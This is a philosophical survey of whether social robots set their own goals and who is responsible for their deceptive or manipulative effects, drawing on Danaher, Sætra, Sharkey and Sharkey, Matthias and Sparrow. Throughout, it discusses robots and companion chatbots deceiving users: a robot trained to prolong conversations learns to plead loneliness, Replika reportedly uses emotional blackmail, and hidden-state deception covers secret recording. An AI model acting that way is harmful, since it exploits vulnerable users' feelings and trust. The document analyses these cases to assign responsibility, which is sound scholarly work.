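# Goal autonomy of social robots and responsibility for their deceptive effects

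## Social robots, deception and the ways a robot can have a goal

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people socially, through speech, gesture or expression. One of the best known is Paro, a furry robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, which the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata began developing in the 1990s. Care homes use it to calm people with dementia. When someone strokes it, it blinks, moves its flippers and cries like a seal. Sony sells a robot dog, Aibo, as a household pet. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations without waiting for a command, and its head swivels and lights up as it talks. Since 2024, part of its conversation has come from a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text.

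Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes social robots as robots that can "appear to express and perceive human emotions". He borrows a scale from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal that runs from robotic pets, which merely evoke social feelings, to "sociable" robots, which have internal goals and a model of the people around them. He adds that people attribute motives and feelings more strongly to robots that are more interactive and humanlike. Many of these attributions are false, and they affect what people do. People disagree about who is responsible for such effects, and much of the disagreement is about whether a robot can have goals of its own.

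### Deception and manipulation

Suppose a home robot says "I'll be lonely if you go" when its owner says goodnight. The owner may come to believe that the robot feels lonely and stay up another half hour.

This is deception in the broad sense, because it causes someone to hold a false belief. In a narrower sense, the deceiver must also intend the false belief. Philosophers disagree about which sense is right, and some works use both. For example, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) defines deception as a deliberate act but also counts humanlike design as deceptive even when the designer did not intend to mislead.

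The extra half hour raises the question of manipulation, which means influencing what someone does or wants by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, with or without a false belief. An owner who knows that the machine feels nothing may still find it rude to walk out. Formosa cites the Computers as Social Actors research, which found that people extend norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers. A robot can exploit that habit without changing what anyone believes. Babel and colleagues discuss something similar to the goodnight line in Replika, a companion chatbot with no body, which researchers have recorded using emotional blackmail to keep users talking.

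The philosopher John Danaher sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the signal misrepresents the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot gives a patient a false picture of their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need. In superficial state deception, the signal suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot weeps in sympathy it does not feel. In hidden state deception, the signal conceals a capacity that the robot does have. Danaher's example, taken from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

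If the home robot feels no loneliness, its goodnight line counts as superficial state deception. Danaher doubts that most cases of this kind are really deception. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so a robot that behaved fully and consistently as if it felt affection would give its owner good reason to believe the affection was real. He is far more troubled by hidden state deception, which he compares to betrayal. The goodnight line could also involve this second kind if, for example, the robot logged which remarks kept its owner in the room and gave no sign of doing so.

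Babel and colleagues are stricter about claims to feeling. Their framework has four levels. A level 0 system makes no claim to be humanlike. A level 1 system has humanlike features but openly says that it is a machine. A level 2 system talks as if it had intentions of its own and does not correct that impression. A level 3 system explicitly claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues would allow level 3 only in life-or-death situations, such as when a system tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". A robot that pleads at bedtime makes the same sort of claim for a much less serious reason.

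### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

Danaher counts a misleading signal as deception only if it serves an ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or a third party's. He therefore recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with one man through letters that another man wrote. Answering it for a robot requires an account of what it would mean for an end to be the robot's own.

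The usual vocabulary comes from the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) separated executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals. He and others also call the second kind goal autonomy. In his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he called it the complete and true form of autonomy.

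Both kinds of autonomy are relational. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) describes an agent as autonomous from someone or something, and with respect to a particular goal or resource. A drone that receives a destination and works out the route is autonomous from its operator with respect to the route, but depends on the operator for the destination.

Executive autonomy can be extensive. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a delegated task as an action paired with its intended result. In closed delegation, the client specifies everything and the agent merely executes it, such as playing a particular recording at nine o'clock. In open delegation, the client may specify only the result, such as keeping an elderly woman company, and the agent has to find a plan, choose between alternatives and judge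 the right moment. The agent still chooses only the means, and Falcone and Castelfranchi expressly leave aside the possibility that it has goals of its own. They note that the more intelligent and autonomous the agent is, the more likely it is to do something the client did not expect.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a further goal. A robot whose final goal is to keep its owner company may form the instrumental goal of learning her grandchildren's names. Nobody gave it that goal, but the goal is valuable only because it serves the final one. Since a robot can form many instrumental goals and still work entirely for an end that a person chose, the argument over goal autonomy is mostly about final goals.

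The origins of final goals do not divide neatly into the agent's own and someone else's. Castelfranchi's slides trace final goals to evolution, a fixed set of motives chosen by an engineer, imposition from outside, orders and norms that the agent adopts but could violate, and learning. He includes under learning the processes that turn a means into an end. For example, a person who first plays the piano to please a parent may later play for its own sake. Humans do not choose their inborn motives, so an external origin does not by itself show that a goal is not the agent's own.

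### What engineers and philosophers mean by autonomy

Press releases and research papers routinely call robots autonomous but seldom mean that they have goal autonomy. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction. In 238 of them, the word was used only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these meant that the robot works without a human operator, as a robot vacuum does when it cleans a room alone. Only three meant the robot's own goal-oriented involvement in what happens, which still doesn't require the robot to choose the goal. Work on software agents uses a definition similar to the most common one for robots. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without user involvement, so a program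 designed only to do sums unsupervised has high autonomy.

In philosophy, autonomy means self-government. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, quotes Kant's phrase for it, to "give oneself the law". He observes that engineers usually assume the opposite, that a machine has a fixed purpose against which they can judge its actions. A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres, but its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, was set from the start. Totschnig thinks that an artificial agent could in principle come to change its final goal, but he does not claim that anyone can build such an agent today.

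The double meaning of "autonomous" matters for blame. An engineer who calls a companion robot autonomous means only that nobody is steering it. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) warns that people who hear a machine called autonomous also tend to expect it to be able to act morally and take responsibility, and proposes "independence" as a more modest word.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. If an owner can revoke or override the goals, the agent is a delegate. A so-called autonomous car is therefore a delegate as long as the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, while a robot whose maker wrote its goals and then gave up all authority over them would be autonomous. This definition is useful for questions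 of control, but it does not determine whether a goal is the robot's own in the sense that interests Totschnig.

### Hand-programmed and learned behaviour

Behaviour is hand-programmed when a person wrote the rule or wording behind it. For example, someone decided that the robot should play a certain sentence when the microphone picks up the word "goodnight", and anyone who reads the code can find that rule. Learned behaviour results from training on data, rewards or simulated evolution, without a person writing the rule.

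In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the machine tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. The developer chooses the objective, the quantity that training increases, such as a user's rating or the length of a conversation. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, write that the programmer supplies the task through the reward and the machine discovers the solution. They add that, up to the time of their writing, people had always provided the final goals.

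Real companion robots mix the two. A language model learns how to talk from text and further training. The company that sells the robot then writes instructions for the model by hand, in ordinary language, perhaps that it should be warm and ask about the owner's day. The model itself generates the sentences the robot says at bedtime.

### Responsibility and liability

A person is morally responsible for something when they can justifiably be blamed or praised for it. Philosophers commonly hold that this requires control and knowledge. If someone shoves a man's arm into a vase, the man has no control over the breakage. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle controls the syringe but does not know what is in it. Ignorance does not always excuse people, because they can be at fault for not knowing what they should have found out. Responsibility therefore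 depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a careful person in the same position could have expected this kind of effect.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. In many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Someone can also be morally at fault without being liable, since many cruel lies break no law. So a court could order a robot company to pay without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame.

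With robots, the candidates for either are usually the developer, who designs and trains the machine, and the deployer, such as a care home, who puts it to use with people. Someone may seem answerable for a harm even though no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Three versions of the goodnight line

The home robot that says "I'll be lonely if you go" can have come by its sentence in different ways.

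In version A, a designer wrote the line and the rule that triggers it. She may have wanted to make the product charming or to get people to use it for longer, but the purpose was hers and she knew the words the robot would say.

In version B, the developer trained the robot to have longer conversations. Over many evenings, it more often gave the replies after which people stayed in the room, including talk of loneliness. The developer chose the objective, but nobody wrote the sentence about loneliness, and the developer may never have seen it. The robot has at least executive autonomy. It is disputed whether such training also involves a small degree of goal setting.

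In version C, which is imaginary, the robot has adopted keeping company as an end of its own. It might have started out like version B, seeking company as a means to a higher score, but it would now go on seeking company even if the score no longer depended on it. Such a robot would have goal autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense. Pianca and Santucci called the ability to set one's own final goals entirely hypothetical in present machines.

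The owner hears the same words in all three cases, and may form the same false belief and lose the same half hour of sleep. The question is whether social robots set goals or only carry out goals that people gave them, and what that implies about who is responsible for deceptive and manipulative effects. A further question is whether the answer changes when the line is learned, as in version B, instead of written, as in version A.

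There are four competing views on how a social robot's goals bear on responsibility for deception. The first is that robots only carry out human goals, and humans are responsible for the deception. The second is that learning can put a robot's behaviour beyond the control and knowledge of everyone involved, so that nobody is fully responsible. The third, held by some philosophers, is that a robot can itself deceive and bear part of the responsibility. The fourth is that the effect on the listener is what matters, regardless of anyone's goal.

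## The view that robots only carry out human goals and humans answer for the deception

*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) attributes a line such as "I'll be lonely if you go" to the company rather than to the robot that says it. Sætra argues that a robot cannot deceive anyone but can be "the tool of deception", much like an elaborate costume that a designer wears to a masquerade. Social robots often flatter and please people, but in his view they do so to reach a goal that the designer fixed in advance, not out of any desire of their own. On this view, people are responsible for both version A of the goodnight line, which a designer wrote, and version B, which came out of training.

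### Authors and actors

In *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (2021), Sætra bases his account of responsibility on Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes called a person natural if his words and actions are his own, and artificial if they represent someone else's. The artificial person is an actor, and whoever owns the words is their author. Hobbes chiefly wanted to explain how a government can act in its citizens' name, but Sætra extends the scheme to machines. A robot can be an actor, since it speaks and acts, but only a natural person can own its words and actions. Every statement by a robot therefore has a human author, who may be the producer, the distributor or the owner who put the robot to use.

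This scheme does not on its own settle who is responsible for a line that nobody wrote. Hobbes held that a representative's promises bind the person he represents only within the authority that person gave him. A company could similarly argue that it authorised its robot to make conversation but not to plead loneliness. Sætra therefore needs another reason to hold the company responsible, and he finds it in the decision to build and deploy the robot.

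### Machines that nobody can predict

One of Sætra's examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Its developers could not foresee its moves, which went beyond what even top players understood. Sætra still credits the developers with the win, arguing that they beat Lee through their skill at programming, as a weak person in a powered exoskeleton might beat the strongest man in the world.

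Sætra treats blame in the same way. Suppose someone connects a gun to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute, points the gun at the street and lets it fire whenever the program picks 1. The gun kills a passer-by, and the builder tells the police that he had no idea when it would fire. This obviously doesn't excuse him. Sætra concludes that makers remain responsible even for acts they could not have foreseen, because they chose to build an unpredictable machine.

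Sætra also argues that if unpredictability excused developers, they would gain by building opaque machines or pretending that their machines were opaque. They would also take more risks, because other people would suffer the consequences. A robot company that never checked which remarks its product had learned would be better off than a competitor that did. Sætra would reverse the burden of proof, so that designers of opaque systems answer for any action unless they can show that it came from something other than their design. He accepts that developers may not be responsible when a third party has modified the machine, but he attributes code written by a machine to the people behind that machine.

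The gun example supports less than Sætra draws from it. The builder does not know when the gun will fire, but he knows exactly what kind of harm it will do. A developer who trains a robot to hold longer conversations may not know what kind of harm to expect, and foreseeability concerns the kind of harm. Sætra's example of an autonomous car released on public streets to learn driving by trial and error is closer to the developer's case. Whoever releases the car knows that it will make mistakes, though not which ones, and that is enough to make the release reckless. A companion robot that tries out different remarks on its owner every evening resembles this car, provided the developer realises what the robot is doing.

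Sætra uses "responsibility" to mean accountability, and he expressly sets aside moral culpability, the question of whether someone acted wrongly. He regards accountability as a political matter, since a society has to decide how much risk it will accept for the sake of innovation. A rule that makers always answer for their machines might be good even if some of those makers had done nothing wrong.

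### "Programmed or trained"

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reach a similar position. They consider in turn whether the robot, its users or its makers could be responsible, and immediately rule out the robot because even an autonomous one "can do only what it has been programmed or trained to do". People either write its program or set up the conditions in which it learns. Sharkey and Sharkey apply this both to robots whose deceptive behaviour a programmer coded by hand and to robots that evolved it, since people chose the objective and the environment in which the robots evolved.

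Users' responsibility is less clear, because some of them willingly join in the illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about this, since a robot that seems to need care is hard to resist, especially for young children and vulnerable old people. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that users, developers and marketers share responsibility. Marketers contribute when they exaggerate, for example by describing the toy robot Cozmo as having "real emotions".

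Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers responsible for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it. Developers and sellers need not have intended it, since Sharkey and Sharkey think deception can occur without any intention to deceive. The makers of a robot pet may want only to amuse and educate a child, but they should expect some children to take it for a living animal. Sharkey and Sharkey's claim is narrower than Sætra's. If no careful developer could have expected the goodnight line in version B, Sætra would still hold the developer responsible, but Sharkey and Sharkey would not.

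The phrase "programmed or trained" also obscures a difference between the versions. The designer in version A chose the sentence, while the developer in version B chose only the objective. Everything the robot does is a product of its training, but something similar holds for people. Parents choose much of the setting in which a child learns to talk, and they praise the child for some remarks and scold the child for others, yet nobody holds them responsible for every lie the child tells as an adult. So something about the robot besides its dependence on human choices must explain why people answer for what it does.

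### Robots as artefacts

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Deborah Johnson both base this view on what robots are. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), Bryson argued that people design, make, own and operate robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will acquire their intelligence. The title refers to ownership. Bryson thought that people who treat a robot as a person, and forget that it is property, will assign responsibility wrongly.

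In a 2006 article, Johnson called computer systems moral entities but not moral agents. Designers and users build their purposes into a system, so its behaviour has moral significance, but the system has no mental states and so cannot intend anything. In 2018, Johnson and Mario Verdicchio compared the apparent suffering of animals and robots. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Sharkey and Sharkey, that the appearance of suffering in a robot is a deception. Since the robot intends nothing, any intention to deceive must be a person's.

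Bryson helped write the principles of robotics published by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The fourth principle, which begins "Robots are manufactured artefacts", is that designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design and should make it clear that the robot is a machine. The rule against deceptive design fits version A better than version B, because a developer can train a robot without designing any particular deception into it. The transparency requirement applies to both.

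### The people behind a depiction

Most people who talk to a social robot know it is a machine. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain why people still talk to it by comparing robots to puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. An owner of Sony's robot dog Aibo can attend to the plastic machine with its battery, to the machine as a model of a dog, or to the imaginary dog it portrays. On an online forum, owners wrote that Aibo got angry or sad, yet 75 per cent of their postings also contained words such as "battery" or "computer". In Denmark, a robot serving water said "Cheers!" in English to a woman, who lifted her glass and answered "Cheers". She then turned to her companions and spoke Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a real English-speaking waiter.

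Clark and Fischer call the people responsible for a depiction its authorities. For a robot, these are its designers, makers and owners. Clark and Fischer compare most social robots to employees who act on behalf of a principal. If a server in a bakery cheats a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. In the same way, a pupil may blame a robot tutor for its errors but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. Unlike a puppet's controls, a robot's are hidden, which makes it harder to tell who the principals are.

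If the owner of the home robot is playing along like this, she may hold no false belief at bedtime, because she knows that the lonely character is imaginary. The line deceives her only if she forgets that it is pretence or never understood that it was. Clark and Fischer note that children take years to understand depictions fully. The line can still manipulate her, because people have real feelings about characters they know to be invented. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer cite, about 20 per cent of 150 students cried at a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*.

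In a commentary the journal published on the article, Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people conceive of them as depictions. The first claim could be true without the second. If an owner took her robot for a friend, it could still be a depiction with a company behind it, and her mistake would not reduce the company's responsibility. In another commentary, *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions*, Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023) object to the claim about how people conceive of robots. They argue that people are willing to hold a robot responsible in some contexts, such as when neither its user nor its programmer could predict what it did.

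### A line without a scriptwriter

The comparison with ventriloquism works best when someone chooses the words. When a robot that runs on a language model says goodnight, many people have contributed to the line, including the writers of the training text, the firm that trained the model and the company that instructed it to be warm, but none of them composed it. Clark and Fischer have a closer parallel in the actress who plays Snow White at Disneyland. Disney gave her the role, but she improvises her conversations with visitors. No person improvises the robot's words, so either they have no author or authorship must require less than choosing the words.

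Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, offer a way to hold someone responsible for robot behaviour that nobody scripted. They replace the puppeteer with a deployer, who has assumed responsibility for putting the robot among people but may not have programmed it or have direct control over it. Similarly, a theatre that stages improvised comedy has to answer for an abusive show even though it wrote none of the jokes. But Cameron and colleagues are studying trust, and they define the deployer as whoever the user believes to be responsible. Users can be wrong about this. For example, a care-home resident may trust the manager who introduced the robot and never have heard of the company that trained it to prolong conversations.

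### The argument from goals

These writers give several reasons for holding people responsible. The reason that depends on goals can take the form of an argument:

1. A social robot's final goals come from people.
2. An agent is responsible for a deception only if it set the goal that the deception served.
3. So the robot is not responsible for its deceptions.
4. Whoever sets an agent's goal is responsible for the means that the agent takes to it.
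5. So the people who set the robot's goal are responsible for its deceptions.

The final goals of present robots, including the one in version B, plausibly come from people. The robot in version C would be an exception, but it is imaginary.

The claim that agents are responsible only when they set the goal themselves is much less plausible. Suppose a manager orders a salesman to tell customers that a crashed car has never been in an accident. Selling the car is the manager's goal, and the salesman may not care whether it sells, but he is still to blame for the lie. Clark and Fischer's bakery server would also be to blame if her employer had told her to cheat.

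A defender can reply that the salesman has goals of his own, such as keeping his job, and that he adopted the manager's goal when he could have refused, which the robot could not do. This is a good reply, but it changes the premise, because responsibility now depends on whether an agent can set goals, even if it is serving someone else's.

That capacity doesn't seem to make the salesman blameworthy either. A cat that has had breakfast may cry to the next person who enters the kitchen, who concludes that nobody has fed it. The cat is pursuing its own goal and causes a false belief, but it is not morally responsible. Unlike the cat, the salesman can understand that the customer has a claim to the truth, and he can let that stop him. A robot without any grasp of moral reasons has the same excuse as the cat, even in version C, where it seeks company for its own sake.

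Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) defend an excuse of this kind. They argue that nothing can have a right to act freely unless it can recognise the same right in others and is open to blame or punishment for violating it. Since autonomous machines do not meet this condition, they can act only on a right that their users lend them.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) offers a different reply, which still rests on the origin of goals. It draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. On this view, even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because of how it came to be. The salesman is different because nobody engineered his values. But in Mele's best-known example, brainwashers override a woman's own values with those of a harder-working colleague. A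 new robot has no values to override, so its training may be closer to an upbringing than to brainwashing. People do blame adults whose parents raised them to cheat, at least if those adults understand what is wrong with cheating.

The premise that whoever sets a goal is responsible for the means also needs a limit. Suppose the manager asks only for higher sales, and the salesman forges a safety certificate. If the manager set a reasonable target, checked the paperwork and had no warning, he is hardly to blame for the forgery. A developer who chose conversation length as the objective could claim the same excuse for the goodnight line.

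The best answer to this developer is that she delegated to a robot that cannot tell right from wrong. The manager could leave honesty to the salesman because the salesman understands it. The developer has to consider which methods the robot's objective will favour, test for them and rule out the harmful ones herself. The robot is excused because it lacks moral understanding, but people must take more care for the same reason. Whether the developer is to blame depends on whether she took that care, which is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's test.

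Some harms are nobody's fault, so people are not necessarily to blame just because the robot cannot be. Sætra's argument from incentives is more useful. It can justify making a company answer for an effect it could not have foreseen, though it does not show that anyone at the company acted badly.

The problem of which people should answer remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people and technical components share tasks in ways that make it hard to link a result to any one person. Sætra includes the owner who deploys the robot among the deception's possible authors, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke focus on the person who uses a machine to pursue her goals. In the bedtime case, the owner and user is the woman who loses half an hour of sleep. She switched the robot on, but she did not choose the goal of longer conversations and may not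 know about it. Danaher's Cyrano question of whose goal the line serves does help here, because the answer points to the company that wanted her to keep talking rather than to her.

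## The view that learning leaves nobody fully responsible

The company that wanted longer conversations can say in its defence that it did not choose the sentence about loneliness and that nobody there knew the robot would say it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this kind of defence can be sound. In his view, a learning machine can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and the title of his paper gave this problem its name.

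### How makers lose control

Matthias starts from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what it will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it as instructed. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect that.

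This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will improve on average, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog Aibo learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a small child while running around the flat. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

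He describes programmers losing control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. Someone who trains a neural network, a program that stores what it learns as numerical weights, cannot tell from the weights what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the machine also learns on the job, those tests go out of date, and it has to make mistakes to improve. A mobile robot works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later. Users and surroundings gain influence over the machine as its maker loses it.

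The operator cannot take over the maker's responsibility, since she cannot predict the machine either and often cannot supervise it. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be fairly blamed. He attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine, but does not ask whether a machine could deserve blame, because he is concerned with human responsibility. He also thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines.

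This argument only partly fits version B of the goodnight line, in which the robot learned to plead because it was trained to prolong conversations. The developer has little chance to check each new habit if the robot keeps learning in the owner's home, but she can test it thoroughly if she fixes its behaviour before selling it. The claim that society cannot do without the machine is also weaker here. Matthias was thinking of planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Nobody needs a robot that learns to keep people talking, and the company could have chosen another objective.

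### From weapons to companions

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery to fire, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him if the weapon really chose its own target. He argues that the machine can't be responsible either, because whatever is responsible must be an appropriate target for punishment, and a thing can be punished only if it can suffer.

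Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers. These children are autonomous enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to be responsible for them.

Sparrow's argument requires more than unpredictability. He accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict it, it may be comparable to artillery, in which case the officer remains responsible. Holding the officer responsible becomes difficult when the machine has internal states that function as ends. Unless training has already given the robot ends of its own, version B is therefore closer to artillery, and only the imaginary version C, which seeks company for its own sake, is close to a child soldier. Matthias's argument relies on unpredictability alone, so it more seriously challenges the view that someone is responsible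 for what present companion robots do.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed a soldier and why. An owner who discovers that her robot's affection came from a scoring system may also want an explanation. But banning every product that might mislead someone through nobody's fault would be excessive.

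Unlike a bombing, a misplaced attachment can grow over hundreds of evenings without any single remark causing it, and the owner may not notice any harm or may deny it. This makes the harm harder to prove, but the company may find it easier to discover, because a pattern across thousands of conversations is more predictable than one remark and the company may have the records. If the company sees the pattern and leaves the robot unchanged, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

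### Many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and companies can create responsibility gaps even without machines that learn. One cause is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to be to blame for it.

Version A, the hand-programmed robot, could have this problem if several people had shared the designer's work. Suppose a scriptwriter writes some affectionate lines for a children's toy, and an engineer adds a feature that plays one at random when someone says goodnight. A sales team then markets the toy to care homes, and a nurse puts it beside a confused resident's bed. Each of them has done something fairly innocent, and none knew everything the others had done.

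A hobbyist who trains a robot alone has no colleagues to share the blame with, but she may still be unable to predict what it will say. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, therefore treats the problem of many hands separately from the loss of control and knowledge.

A commercial robot that runs on a language model is likely to have both problems. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that the robot's independence reduces the blame its makers deserve, and that a large team then spreads the remaining blame over many people. However, several people can each be fully to blame for the same act, as when five people push a stranger's car into a river. The members of a robot company have a better excuse only because each may not know what the others' work will add up to, and it is often somebody's job to find that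 out.

### What exactly goes missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide responsibility into four kinds. Culpability, the kind that concerned Matthias, means deserving blame for wrongdoing. Moral accountability is a duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, and public accountability is the corresponding duty of public bodies towards the public. Active responsibility involves recognising and carrying out one's duty to prevent harm.

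A companion robot could create a gap in any of these kinds of responsibility. Suppose a son asks why the robot told his mother, who owns it, that it would be lonely. If the staff can say only that such remarks scored well, moral accountability is missing, whether or not anyone deserves blame. If a city council gave the robot to isolated residents and can't get an explanation from the manufacturer, public accountability is missing too.

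The gap in active responsibility begins earlier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that their harmful effects are not her concern. A manager at a robot company might similarly take long conversations as proof that owners are happy and never ask what keeps them talking. This kind of gap does not excuse the robot company's manager, because she could have asked.

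Danaher adds the retribution gap, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. He thinks strict liability, which does not depend on fault, or an insurance fund could provide compensation. Neither would satisfy people who want to see a culprit suffer. In Danaher's account, retribution is appropriate only for intended harm, recklessness or gross negligence, not ordinary carelessness.

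People are unlikely to want revenge when a robot makes someone lose half an hour of sleep, but they might if it led a widow to give up her friends. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds to Danaher by arguing against relying on the intuitions behind the wish to punish. It treats them as deontological, meaning that they judge some acts to be right or required whatever their consequences. Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. He worries partly that people who badly want a culprit may scapegoat someone innocent.

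He also cites research suggesting that people hold robots more responsible the more humanlike they are, and warns that companies could design robots to attract blame that the companies themselves deserve. This worry is especially relevant to social robots, because an expressive face and a pleading voice could attract such blame even if the designers chose them only for charm.

### Knowingly taking a risk

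Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, like Sætra, hold people to account for the decision to use an unpredictable machine, but they think this decision can also make someone culpable. Their example is a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads when she knows nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure that the company's engineers, who have less power over that decision, are culpable.

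Matthias partly concedes the point in a note. He says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the lift's specific behaviour. The distinction may not matter much to the executive on the 34th floor who missed his meeting, since he has someone to blame in either case.

Danaher considers the view that it is reckless to create any highly autonomous machine that could do harm. He rejects it because people do not call the makers of other useful devices reckless on these grounds, and because it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. He is right to reject so broad a rule. Almost any machine could harm someone, so anyone who accuses a maker of recklessness has to identify a danger that the maker should have taken seriously.

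In a more careful version of the reply, Porter argues that a harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate a task to a machine, even if they later could not control it and did not know what it was doing. This alone does not make them blameworthy, but they are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine did not morally justify the risk. Keeping an isolated woman company, for example, might justify some risk that she will become too attached to a robot, but keeping her talking so that she renews a subscription would justify much less.

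### The sentence and the kind of sentence

The developer in version B could not have predicted that the robot would say "I'll be lonely if you go" to this woman on this evening, but she might have predicted that a robot trained to prolong conversations would eventually plead with people to stay. Matthias's argument excuses her if responsibility requires foreseeing the exact sentence, but it may not if foreseeing that kind of sentence is enough.

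Matthias sets the stricter requirement for foresight. He says that the manufacturer cannot predict the lift's "specific behaviour", and he dismisses statistical predictions because they do not rule out errors. But the builder of Sætra's randomly firing gun could not predict its behaviour that precisely either, and he had no excuse.

The same reasoning applies to Matthias's machines. A lift that minimises the average wait could leave one person waiting a very long time, and its designers could have set a maximum wait. The makers of the galloping robot dog could not have known that it would discover this gait, but they could have expected a robot that experiments with movement to bump into people, and they could have limited its speed near children.

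It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the kind of behaviour that developers have to foresee to be responsible for it. The goodnight line can be described as a claim to be lonely, a plea to stay, a way to prolong a conversation or an undesirable remark. If developers only have to foresee that the robot might do something undesirable, nobody will ever have an excuse, and Danaher's objection about unfairness applies again. If they have to foresee every detail, even the designer in version A has an excuse, since she did not know which owner would lose sleep on which night.

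A sensible test is whether the description would have helped a careful developer to take precautions. "Something undesirable" is too vague to help. If the description is "pleads with people to stay", she can simulate a thousand users saying goodnight before selling the robot, read its replies and retrain it if it often pleads, all without having to guess the exact words in advance.

How much a developer can foresee also depends on when she works and what evidence about training is available. The first developer to reward long conversations had a better excuse than one who does so after reading that companion chatbots have used emotional blackmail to keep people talking.

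Foreseeing a kind of harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Porter imagines an adaptive lifting robot in a well-run care home. An elderly resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a noisy lawnmower runs outside, and the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. The designers could have foreseen that a lifting robot might use too much force, though nobody would have thought of the lawnmower. If they had tested the robot properly and set sensible limits, they would have been unlucky rather than negligent.

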